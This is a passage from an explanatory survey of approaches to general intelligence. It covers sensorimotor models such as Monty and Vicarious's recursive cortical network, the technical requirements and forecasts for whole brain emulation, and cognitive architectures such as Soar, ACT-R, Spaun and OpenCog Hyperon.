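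*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) criticises Monty for discarding the order of sensations, which the theory treats as fundamental. Ignoring order lets Monty recognise a mug along a path it has never taken, but it would be a serious problem with speech or a melody, where the order carries the meaning.

The theory is also meant to cover abstract ideas in society and mathematics, using reference frames for concepts instead of physical objects. Leadholm and colleagues tested only the perception of single, rigid objects. They left moving objects, objects made of parts, and actions that change the world for future work. Monty's results support reference frames as an efficient way to learn shapes, but provide no evidence yet that the same procedure can produce language or reasoning. The experiments also did not test whether cortical columns work this way.

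### Vicarious and the recursive cortical network

Dileep George, who wrote the 2009 HTM paper with Hawkins, later co-founded the company Vicarious. Its recursive cortical network (RCN) used ideas from neuroscience to read distorted text, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Crowded letters are hard for a program to read because separating them and recognising them each depend on the other. RCN had a model of how letters produce images, so it could do both together. If three strokes could be "rn" or "m", for example, it could look for the reading that best fitted the whole image.

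Vicarious first announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs 90% of the time, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 claims to have beaten it. The company published its method in *Science* in 2017. In *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, George reports that RCN beat deep networks at reading text in photographs with 300 times less data. This is good evidence that the right built-in structure can replace a lot of training data, at least for letters.

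RCN's main attraction was that it combined recognizing objects, separating them and reasoning about their hidden parts. The Next Web (2020) reported that deep networks could learn each of these, but not all of them together. Trained networks have since become much more versatile. Intrinsic, a robotics software company at Alphabet, acquired Vicarious, according to a notice on Vicarious' *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model* (2018), and George moved to DeepMind. *3D Object Perception Transformer* (Kalra, 2026) describes Intrinsic's newer system, a single trained network that finds objects and estimates their orientation. It came first in 7 of the 11 tracks of the BOP Challenge 2025. Intrinsic may have changed its approach for commercial reasons, but the change fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

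## What would emulating a whole human brain require?

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain, so its builders would not have to explain how the brain thinks or find a procedure in the cortex that produces anything like human thought when a computer runs it. Nobody has yet found such a procedure.

### The argument and its premises

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the technical side in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), usually called the roadmap. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a compact version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). Together, their reasoning is roughly this:

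1. The brain is a physical system, and its behaviour follows from how its parts affect each other.
2. At some level of detail coarser than atoms, a computer can calculate everything about those parts that matters for thinking.
3. People will be able to scan a human brain at that level and run the result.
4. The running copy would do what the brain does, so it would be generally intelligent.

The first premise is the least disputed. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who reject the conclusion, are materialists.

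Sandberg and Bostrom called the second premise scale separation, meaning that below some level, the details make no difference to what happens above it. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are a small example, because they reproduce the spike without describing individual ion channels. Nobody has shown the same for a whole brain, and the computing power and storage an emulation needs depend enormously on where the level lies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the roadmap's estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). The storage estimates range from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits, and the higher figure is nearly 90,000 times the world's digital storage capacity in 2025.

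If thinking depended on the movements of individual atoms, the second premise would fail and emulation would be infeasible. Simulations of the atoms in an ion channel usually cover less than a microsecond, and a few microseconds on the fastest computers, but channels can take milliseconds or longer to open.

The copy does not have to do exactly what the original brain would have done, however. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating any deviation smaller than the brain's own noise, which is the variation from one trial to the next in the same brain. This is reasonable, since a person who hears the same question twice will not produce the same spikes both times.

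The third premise is about engineering. Someone would have to record living brains, map the wiring of a dead one and run the resulting model.

### Recording living brains

Modellers need recordings of neural activity in living animals to fit the values that a wiring diagram leaves out, and to test the finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once while resolving single spikes. The table shows some of the largest recordings they list.

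| Animal and method | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the brain's neurons | Readings a second | Single spikes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva, calcium imaging | Over 70,000 | 70–80% | About 1 | No |
| Zebrafish larva, voltage imaging | 25,000–33,000 | 25–33% | Over 200 | Yes |
| Mouse, calcium imaging | Up to 1 million | About 1% | 2 | No |
| Mouse, voltage imaging | Over 300 | Under 0.001% | 400 | Yes |
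| Human, electrode probe | About 100 | About a billionth | Millisecond precision | Yes |

In calcium imaging, a neuron glows when calcium enters it after a spike. The glow is too slow to separate spikes that come close together. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to voltage, but it is newer, and the zebrafish result comes from a single fish. The human figure comes from probes that surgeons inserted for 10 to 20 minutes at a time during brain operations.

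Physical limits are the main obstacle to recording every neuron in a mammal's brain. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can make out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage tissue. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years since the 1950s, and faster since optical methods arrived. At the five-year pace, going from a million neurons to 86 billion would take 16.4 doublings, or about 82 years. Light scattering is a good reason to doubt that the trend will last that long.

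The larval zebrafish is the most promising vertebrate for now, and ZAPBench is a standard test for models of its brain activity. The test uses a two-hour recording of one larva, made with its head held still and its tail free. Electrodes picked up the signals by which the fish tried to swim, and the scene around it moved to match. The fish went through nine tasks, such as holding its position against a moving pattern and reacting to flashes of light and dark. Given 10 seconds of activity, a model must predict the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Its score is the average size of its errors.

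One early entry was a network that predicted the raw video of the brain without first identifying individual neurons. It beat methods that used each neuron's activity when both were given only a short stretch of past activity, but not when they were given a longer one. On a task left out of its training, it predicted the next second better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish didn't help.

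None of this required a connectome. But the same team imaged the fish's brain with an electron microscope and expected to finish mapping its wiring in 2026. Researchers could then test directly whether knowing the wiring improves on predictions made from recordings alone.

Since nobody can record a whole mammalian brain this way, Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then using that relationship to fill in the missing values in larger ones. Holler and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for this in the touch area of a mouse's cortex, where a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But synapse strength is only one of the values a model needs, and the worm's wiring predicted its measured responses badly even after Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths.

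### Mapping the wiring

Mapping should be easier to scale up than recording, because a preserved brain doesn't move and microscopes can spend years on it. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for about a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to $10 a neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

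Mammalian neurons are more expensive to trace because they are larger and more branched, which gives the tracing software more chances to make mistakes. If each image covers a depth of 20 nanometres, a millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images. Software that loses the axon on average once in 50,000 images would trace only 37% of millimetre-long axons without a mistake, and many axons are much longer.

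People correct these mistakes by hand. Correcting a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The largest piece of human cortex imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the team had fully checked 104 of them when it released the data.

In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron and then rejects those that don't look like real cells. It made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the same gain applied to a neuron that takes 40 hours to proofread, the work would take about half an hour. Proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still take about 41 billion hours, so a human connectome would need software that works almost without people.

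E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing errors matter less. It uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own barcode-like combination of marker proteins, so software can recognise two pieces of the same cell even if the tissue between them is damaged. In a small volume of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. Using 25 markers that are either present or absent would give 2^25, or about 34 million, barcodes. About 2,600 neurons in a human brain would share each one, but software could usually tell them apart by location. The harder problem is getting the viruses into the cells. One virus that scientists can inject into the bloodstream reaches 5–20% of brain cells, and a person would have to receive it while alive.

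The images would also take up about 2.4 zettabytes of storage (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes) if each point in the scan covers a cube 10 nanometres wide and takes two bytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 × 10^24 cubic nanometres, so the scan would have 1.2 × 10^21 points. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the size of the brain, and about one exabyte (10^18 bytes) for a mouse. Their web summary gives half as much for each, which would fit one byte per point.

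Microscope time is a bigger obstacle to mapping a human connectome than data storage. Imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Storage probably won't prevent it, because one compression method shrinks such images up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. At that rate, 2.4 zettabytes of images would shrink to about 19 exabytes, and large data centres can already hold several exabytes.

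Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can image it, might eventually be faster. In its best demonstration for dense wiring, an ordinary light microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. Faster microscopes exist, but researchers have not yet combined their speed with the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

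### Running the model

For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, using point neurons and neurons with five compartments. Multiplying by the 86 billion neurons of a human brain gives

0.3 million × 86 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

4 million × 86 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s

15 to 30 kilobytes × 86 billion ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

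The American supercomputer El Capitan can do up to 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes (5.4 × 10^15 bytes) of fast memory, so in theory it could run such a model in real time.

This estimate is too low for an ordinary simulation, mainly because of the synapses. The human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion of them, and a standard program updates each one every 0.1 milliseconds, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^18 updates a second. Even spread over all 86 billion neurons, this is 19 million updates per neuron a second, nearly five times the higher of the two figures above. If each update takes six operations, the total is about 10^19 FLOP/s, the same figure that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a human brain in their web summary.

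A program could use far less computation if it updated each synapse only when a spike arrived there. Neurons in the human cortex often fire about 0.5 to 4 times a second on average, so this would take roughly 10^14 to 10^15 updates a second. Neuromorphic chips work this way, but most software for simulating brains on graphics chips does not. The method saves less computation in dense networks that fire a lot. A program also has to keep updating Hodgkin-Huxley neurons between spikes, because they change continuously.

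Joseph Carlsmith counted spikes at synapses in a similar way in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and arrived at roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. These estimates are for the computing power some program would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. Emulation is harder because it must also reproduce the way the brain does them, including any inefficiencies.

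Even a model that needs 10^19 FLOP/s is fairly simple. It leaves out neuromodulators, glia and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. If simulating each neuron faithfully took hundreds of compartments, the computation required would rise in proportion. The estimate also covers only running the model, not fitting its parameters, which could take a lot of computation too.

Moving data between chips is another difficulty. Over the past two decades, the peak speed of processors has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of the links between them has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. Schons estimates that a human brain model would need 20,000 graphics chips, and that they would spend most of their time moving data.

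### Simulations with as many neurons as a brain

Several groups have run models with about as many neurons as a human brain. Izhikevich, who devised the two-variable neuron model, did it first in 2005 on a cluster of 27 processors. In 2021 Yamazaki's group simulated a human-sized cerebellum, which helps control movement. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex only about 16 billion, so neuron count is a poor guide to thinking ability. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated the whole brain on 14,012 graphics chips, in a model called the Digital Twin Brain.

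| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | 50 days |
| Yamazaki's group, cerebellum only | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | About 10 minutes |
| Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |

The Fudan model is the closest of the three to a model of a particular person, because the team based its wiring on scans of one author's brain. But the scans divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which can hold hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. They showed the density of neurons in each cube and roughly which cubes connect, so the team had to guess which neurons connect to which. The team also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, roughly a fifth to a tenth as many as in a real brain.

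The team adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled those in real brain scans. The correlation was 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. The model can therefore fit a coarse signal, but many different wirings could presumably fit it as well. The team also trained the model to predict how people rated emotional pictures, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655. That is an interesting result for a study of brain scans, but it falls far short of simulating a person who looks at a picture and reacts to it.

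Yamazaki's model passed a somewhat more specific test. It reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its main output cells fired at rates within the range recorded in animals. Its cells were still connected at random, with probabilities that depended on the distance between them.

These simulations therefore mostly test hardware. They show that computers can hold and update a network of this size, though still much more slowly than real time. A real connectome would be harder to run because it has several times more synapses than the Fudan model and researchers couldn't choose its wiring to suit the computer.

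### Would the copy be intelligent?

If the third premise holds, and someone scans a brain accurately and runs it, the fourth premise looks hard to deny. A copy that responds to every question and problem as the person would have is as intelligent as the person by any test of what a machine accomplishes. Whether it is conscious is a separate question.

But the simpler models used to estimate computing requirements would not meet this condition, because they have no long-term plasticity. Adding it means finding the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over days and weeks. A connectome shows the brain at a single moment, and the scan destroys the tissue, so nobody can rescan the same brain a week later to see what has changed.

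The copy would also need a body of some kind, because brains that lose their senses or their means of acting do not keep working normally. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the body might have to resemble the original quite closely, since people's movements are tuned to the length of their limbs and the strength of their muscles. Others reply that people who lose a limb or use an artificial cochlea keep their memories and personality. The second view seems more relevant to general intelligence, because a copy that was clumsy at first but could still learn would be no less intelligent than a person getting used to a new prosthetic arm.

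The first human emulation may not copy any particular person, though. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will provide enough, and predicts a generic model without anyone's memories or personality. This weakens the fourth premise, because much of what adults know is stored in the detailed wiring of their own brains, and a model assembled from averages would not contain it. A generic brain might have to learn about the world almost from the beginning, as a child does, which again requires the right rules for plasticity.

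### Plans, costs and forecasts

Most researchers in the field want to emulate smaller animals first. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for an industrial pipeline for flies and fish, and a convincing emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could be ready in three to eight years. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute gives the same range for the fly and the zebrafish, and puts a human emulation a few decades away. The forecasts are not independent, because the institute's Anton Arkhipov wrote the survey of the field with Schons. Nobody has yet fully emulated the worm, so the lower end of the range is ambitious.

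For the mouse, the first large goal is a connectome. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that this would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons argues that with expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER it could be finished in about five years for $100 million, though the same essay elsewhere puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. Both of Schons's figures depend on software doing nearly all the proofreading, and on methods that have each worked on small samples also working together on a whole brain.

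Current work is on a smaller scale. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects. One of them, led by the Allen Institute, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 2–3% of the whole, using two 91-beam electron microscopes. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Another project, led by Harvard, planned to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus. Changes in the agency's funding priorities seem to have affected the project in early 2025, though the technical work appears to be continuing.

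Schons forecasts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both depend on success with a smaller animal. Schons says the mouse could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The human budget also depends on prices continuing to fall. Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

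Many forecasts put AGI earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, the only one of these dates as late as Schons's. The forecasts define AGI differently, and none of the methods has a track record.

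AI could speed up emulation too, as PATHFINDER already has. Schons doubts it will shorten the whole process much, because many of the slow steps are physical. Tissue takes time to fix, swell and stain no matter how good the software is, and each animal needs its own methods for recording its neurons. The field is also small. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

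## Can general intelligence be built as a cognitive architecture?

Schons's optimistic forecast puts a human brain emulation in the late 2040s, mostly because a brain's wiring and chemistry are so hard to measure. People who build cognitive architectures don't need those measurements, because they write the mind's functional parts as ordinary software. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes an architecture as the fixed machinery that learns, stores and applies knowledge, so that only the knowledge should change between tasks.

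### One theory for the whole mind

The idea grew out of frustration with experimental psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied, from how chess players perceive positions to the moon illusion. He also listed 24 either-or questions behind the research, such as whether people process items one at a time or in parallel. Newell admired the experiments but doubted that thirty more years of them would explain human behaviour, because the questions "never seem to be really answered".

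Newell blamed people's flexibility, since the same person may do the same task by very different methods, depending on goals, knowledge and small details of the task. Theories of the time described memory stores and basic operations but left out the control structure that determines which operation comes next. Without it, psychologists could explain almost any result by supposing that the volunteers had used a different method.

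Newell suggested building models complete enough to perform the task they describe, or studying one complex task, such as chess, in full. He also suggested writing a single program that could do many laboratory tasks, taking the instructions for each as a volunteer would. Cognitive architectures grew out of this last idea.

Newell's own candidate for a unified theory of cognition was Soar. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) applied it to typing, logic puzzles, memory, practice effects, understanding sentences, and the stages by which children learn how a balance beam works. He admitted that these accounts varied in depth and offered Soar as one example of such a theory, not the only candidate.

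*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argues that Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* did not deal adequately with "irrelevant specification". A program needs many details before it will run, and some of them are not part of the theory. If the program's behaviour then matches a person's, it is hard to tell which details are responsible. This is a serious problem for Soar as a psychological theory but matters less for AGI, which doesn't have to work as a human mind does.

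### How Soar makes a decision

Soar's knowledge of how to act consists of production rules, which pair a condition with an action. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, illustrate the idea with a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. In Soar, several rules usually contribute to each decision. They propose, compare and carry out operators, which can be physical actions, such as moving forward, or mental ones, such as recalling a fact. Soar repeats the same cycle:

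1. **Input.** Perceptions and recalled memories enter working memory, which holds the current situation and goals.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose condition matches fires, in parallel. Some rules add descriptions, some propose operators, and some state preferences, for example that A is better than B.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules that match the chosen operator carry it out.
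5. **Output.** Commands go to the motor system and other modules.

Sometimes Soar has no operator to propose, no way to choose between several, or no rule for carrying out the one it has chosen. This is an impasse, and Soar responds by creating a substate, a temporary workspace in which the same cycle runs to resolve the impasse. A robot that selects "fetch" but has no rule for fetching can work out in a substate that it must find the object, go to it and pick it up. If the substate reaches an impasse too, Soar creates another one inside it.

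Soar's *Planning and Learning*, a tutorial, shows the process on a small puzzle. An agent has a five-gallon jug, a three-gallon jug and a supply of water, and must end up with exactly one gallon in the smaller jug. It can fill a jug, empty it or pour one into the other. Writing the contents of the larger jug first, the shortest solution is

(0, 0) → (0, 3) → (3, 0) → (3, 3) → (5, 1)

At the start, the rules propose filling either jug but don't rank the two options, so Soar reaches an impasse. In the substate it evaluates each option by trying it on a copy of the situation. Filling the smaller jug gives (0, 3), which isn't the goal and allows several further moves, so the search creates another tie and another substate. An extra rule counts any return to an earlier situation as a failure, which keeps the search from looping. When an imagined sequence reaches (5, 1), Soar marks the move that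 led there as the best one.

At first Soar uses this discovery only to break the most recent tie, then discards it and has to search again at the next step. A learning mechanism called chunking prevents this repeated search. Soar traces back through the rules that produced the result, finds which facts from outside the substate they depended on, and makes those facts the conditions of a new rule. For the last move, the new rule would be roughly "if the goal is one gallon in the smaller jug, and both jugs hold three gallons, then pour the smaller into the larger." The next time the agent reaches (3, 3), the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

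Chunking can also preserve mistakes. In another puzzle in the tutorial, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. With two of each on the right bank, Soar found that sending one missionary across alone led to failure. It then learned to reject every crossing that included one missionary, even though sending one missionary with one cannibal was a step in the solution. The cause was how a programmer had written the rule for moving people, and rewriting that rule fixed the problem.

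In a further version, the programmer added a rule of thumb favoring situations with more people on the far bank. This made the search much faster without chunking but hurt performance with chunking. The puzzle sometimes requires bringing people back, so the rule of thumb was sometimes wrong, and chunking turned its mistakes into permanent rules.

Chunking therefore makes an agent faster at what it can already work out. The agent can chunk only the knowledge used in the substate, although that can include memories, new observations or a person's advice. Soar has other ways to learn, including reinforcement learning, which adjusts its preferences according to reward, and an episodic memory that automatically records each situation. None of them gives a new agent the general knowledge that people have.

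### ACT-R and the timing of thought

ACT-R, developed by John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, is mainly a theory of how people think. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* describes the 2004 version, in which separate modules handle vision, hand movements, memory and goals. Each module passes information to a central rule system through a buffer that holds only one item, and the rule system fires one rule at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds for each. In Soar, by contrast, rules fire in parallel, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that working memory can hold any number of elements. ACT-R's bottlenecks don't make it more capable, but they let it predict when people will slow down or make mistakes.

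Its memory equations make such predictions too. A memory should be easier to recall if the person is likely to need it again, and recent, frequent use is a good sign of that. ACT-R calculates a memory's base-level activation as

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

Each t is the time in seconds since one use of the memory. Suppose a person used a fact 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. The three terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so

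B = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22

The time to retrieve the fact is F·e^(−A), where A is its total activation and F is a latency factor that the modeller sets. With F = 1 and no other source of activation, retrieval takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 seconds. Another use one second ago would add 1 to the sum and cut the time to 0.56 seconds. If the person instead goes another 100 seconds without using the fact, the sum falls to 0.26 and retrieval takes 3.9 seconds.

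Context adds to a memory's activation. In a sample run from the ACT-R (2005) tutorial, the model must decide whether it has seen a sentence that mentions a lawyer and a store. Each word adds 0.5 × 0.907 to the activation of the matching memory, for a total of 0.907. Retrieval takes 0.254 seconds, which implies a latency factor of about 0.63. Another rule then fires, and the simulated hand presses a key 1.084 seconds after the start.

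### How well the models match people

Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a key to show where a stimulus had appeared. Done separately, the tone task took 445 ms on average and the position task 279 ms. When the volunteers did both at once, the times were 456 and 283 ms, so there was almost no interference. This is compatible with a central bottleneck, since an ACT-R model that has one gives nearly the same result. Detecting the tone takes longer than detecting the position, so the two tasks need the central rule system at different moments.

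In *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (2010), Borst, Taatgen and colleagues tested their proposal that people can hold only one intermediate result at a time, such as "3x = 12" while solving an equation. Volunteers alternated between subtracting one digit and typing one letter. The hard version of the subtraction required them to remember whether they had borrowed from the next column, and the hard version of the typing required them to remember a word and their place in it.

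When both tasks were hard, an ACT-R model had to swap one intermediate result for the other at every step, which took time and sometimes retrieved the wrong one. The model's response times fitted those of earlier volunteers with an average R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and its accuracy fitted theirs with an R² of 0.95. A good fit is easier to achieve when the modeller can choose the method and the numbers. But Borst and colleagues took one of the numbers, the 200 ms needed to change an intermediate result, from earlier ACT-R models, and the same model had already accounted for two other experiments.

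They then used the model to predict brain scans before making them. Anderson's group had linked each ACT-R module to a brain region, so a module's activity should raise the blood-oxygen signal there. For one brief burst of activity, the predicted signal after t seconds is

H(t) = m(t/s)^a · e^(−t/s)

The number m sets the curve's size, and s and a set its timing, with a peak after a × s seconds. The predicted signal is the sum of these curves over all the moments when a module is busy. The model predicted a strong effect in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, when both tasks were hard. The scans supported this prediction but not some of the others.

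Predictions made in advance are much better evidence than fits made afterwards, so this mixed result deserves more weight than the R² of 0.99. The result still depends on how modules are mapped to brain regions. *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* tries to improve that mapping with a meta-analysis, and uses mismatches in a difficult multitasking experiment to guide changes to the model.

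These results show that a fixed set of parts and timings can account for human performance on several laboratory tasks. They provide little evidence about general ability, because a person wrote the rules that the model used for each task.

### The Common Model of Cognition

Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma ended up with similar parts. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what they shared as the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components, which *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* matches to parts of the brain:

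| Component | Brain regions |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |
| Long-term memory | Hippocampus and nearby temporal lobe |
| Procedural memory | Basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain |
| Perception | Sensory areas of the cortex |
| Action | Motor cortex |

The agreement between the architectures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Laird and Rosenbloom both developed Soar with Newell, and Soar's memory for facts uses activation equations taken from ACT-R.

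Brain scans offer an outside test. Researchers fit a model in which the activity of each region depends on the others:

dx/dt = Ax + Cu

Here x is a list of the regions' activities, A gives the strength of each connection, u is the outside input, such as a task, and C gives the input's effect on each region. An architecture determines which entries of A can differ from zero. Researchers can then compare designs by how well they explain the scans, with a penalty for complexity. In scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, the Common Model fitted better than rival designs. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) repeated the comparison with people resting in the scanner, and the Common Model again fitted best, this time against six alternatives.

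This is good support for the Common Model over those six rivals. But five regions can have 20 one-way connections between them, and including or omitting each one gives 2^20, or about a million, possible designs, nearly all of them untested. The method also tests only how the regions influence each other, so the prefrontal cortex could have the predicted connections without storing information as the model's working memory does.

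### Spaun: an architecture made of neurons

In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons that carries out functions similar to those of Soar and ACT-R. It receives images of digits and other characters, and draws its answers with a simulated arm. A code at the start of the input specifies which of eight tasks to do. The tasks are copying a digit's style, recognising a digit, learning which option gives the most reward, repeating a list, counting, answering questions about a list, working out a pattern from examples, and solving puzzles like those in intelligence tests.

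Spaun represents each concept as a vector, a long list of numbers that a group of neurons encodes together. To remember the list 4, 7, it combines each digit with its position:

M = P₁ ⊛ FOUR + P₂ ⊛ SEVEN

Circular convolution, written ⊛, mixes two vectors into one of the same length. To find the first digit, Spaun combines M with the approximate inverse of P₁. The result is FOUR plus noise from the other item, and a clean-up step picks the closest known digit. Longer lists add more noise, so Spaun makes more mistakes on them, as people do.

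Spaun shows that spiking neurons can run something like a cognitive architecture, and that one network can switch between tasks without anyone changing its connections. No detailed cortex simulation has done this, although Blue Brain's neurons were far more realistic. But Eliasmith's team decided what each group of neurons should compute and calculated the connection strengths that would produce it. Spaun could learn which option gave the most reward within the reward task, but it could not learn a completely new task. A ninth task would have needed more design work, much as ACT-R needs new rules for a new task.

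### Architectures that aim at AGI

Ben Goertzel and colleagues are building OpenCog Hyperon with the explicit goal of human-level AGI. In Hyperon's design, several methods, including logical inference, evolutionary search and neural networks, share one large network of knowledge called the Atomspace. Goertzel expects the combination to be more capable than its parts because a method that gets stuck can use another's partial results.

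*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) argues that human-level AGI has many interdependent aspects and will not come from simple designs such as current language models "or anything centered on these". That prediction looks weaker now, because the largest advances in mathematics and programming since 2023 have come from systems centred on language models. It could still prove right about some remaining part of general intelligence. The case for Hyperon rests mainly on the breadth of its design and on software for building it, and its developers do not seem to have shown it performing a wide range of tasks at human level.

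LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, follows global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes how small programs in LIDA form coalitions that compete for a workspace of limited capacity. The winning coalition's content goes to the memory and action processes, and its success makes similar content more likely to win later. This design addresses the problem of deciding what to attend to, which any general agent faces.

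LIDA's best practical evidence comes from its predecessor, IDA, which the group built to do the work of US Navy staff who assign sailors to new posts. IDA exchanged emails with sailors and weighed their wishes against the Navy's rules and needs. This was demanding for a program of its time, but it was the only job IDA did. Later work with LIDA has included models of simple laboratory experiments, such as reaction-time tests. These show that its cycle can run at a human pace, but not that the architecture leads to general intelligence.

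### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

Sumers and colleagues write that cognitive architectures became less popular in AI because they work only in domains that a programmer can describe in logical terms, and because they need many rules written in advance.

TacAir-Soar, a set of simulated fighter pilots, illustrates both points. In the late 1990s it took part in a US Air Force simulation with 5,000 participants, including human pilots. This was an impressive test in a changing environment, but TacAir-Soar needed roughly 5,000 rules for one profession, and none of them would help an agent cook a meal or read a contract. Sutton warns against this kind of programming in "The Bitter Lesson".

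Defenders of architectures can reply that agents need not get all their knowledge from programmers, because people could teach them. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension* (2016) describes Rosie, a Soar agent that controls a robotic arm and takes instruction through a chat window. Rosie moves foam blocks between places on a table named the pantry, the stove, the garbage and the table, and a person can click on an object in the camera picture to show which one they mean. Teaching is much easier than writing rules, but Rosie's world is very simple. Rosie perceives only colour, shape and size, and the cooking is simulated.

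Language models provide a much larger source of knowledge. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes three ways for an agent to get this knowledge. A program can store the model's answers where the agent can look them up, the agent can question the model directly, or the model can write programs for the agent to run. The paper also reports that a language-processing pipeline that extracts objects and relationships from text greatly reduced the manual work of preparing knowledge for ACT-R. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a planned Soar robot that would use a language model to translate between speech and symbols and to supply common sense, though little of this integration had been built when the paper appeared.

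*CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that recommends products or other items to users. When its rules can't settle a decision, it sends a description of the impasse to a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The agent gains knowledge it could not have worked out alone and need not ask again in a similar case. But if the model's advice is wrong, chunking could make the mistake permanent, as it did with the rule of thumb about the river. Laird also says that chunking requires a substate to produce the same result every time, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question.

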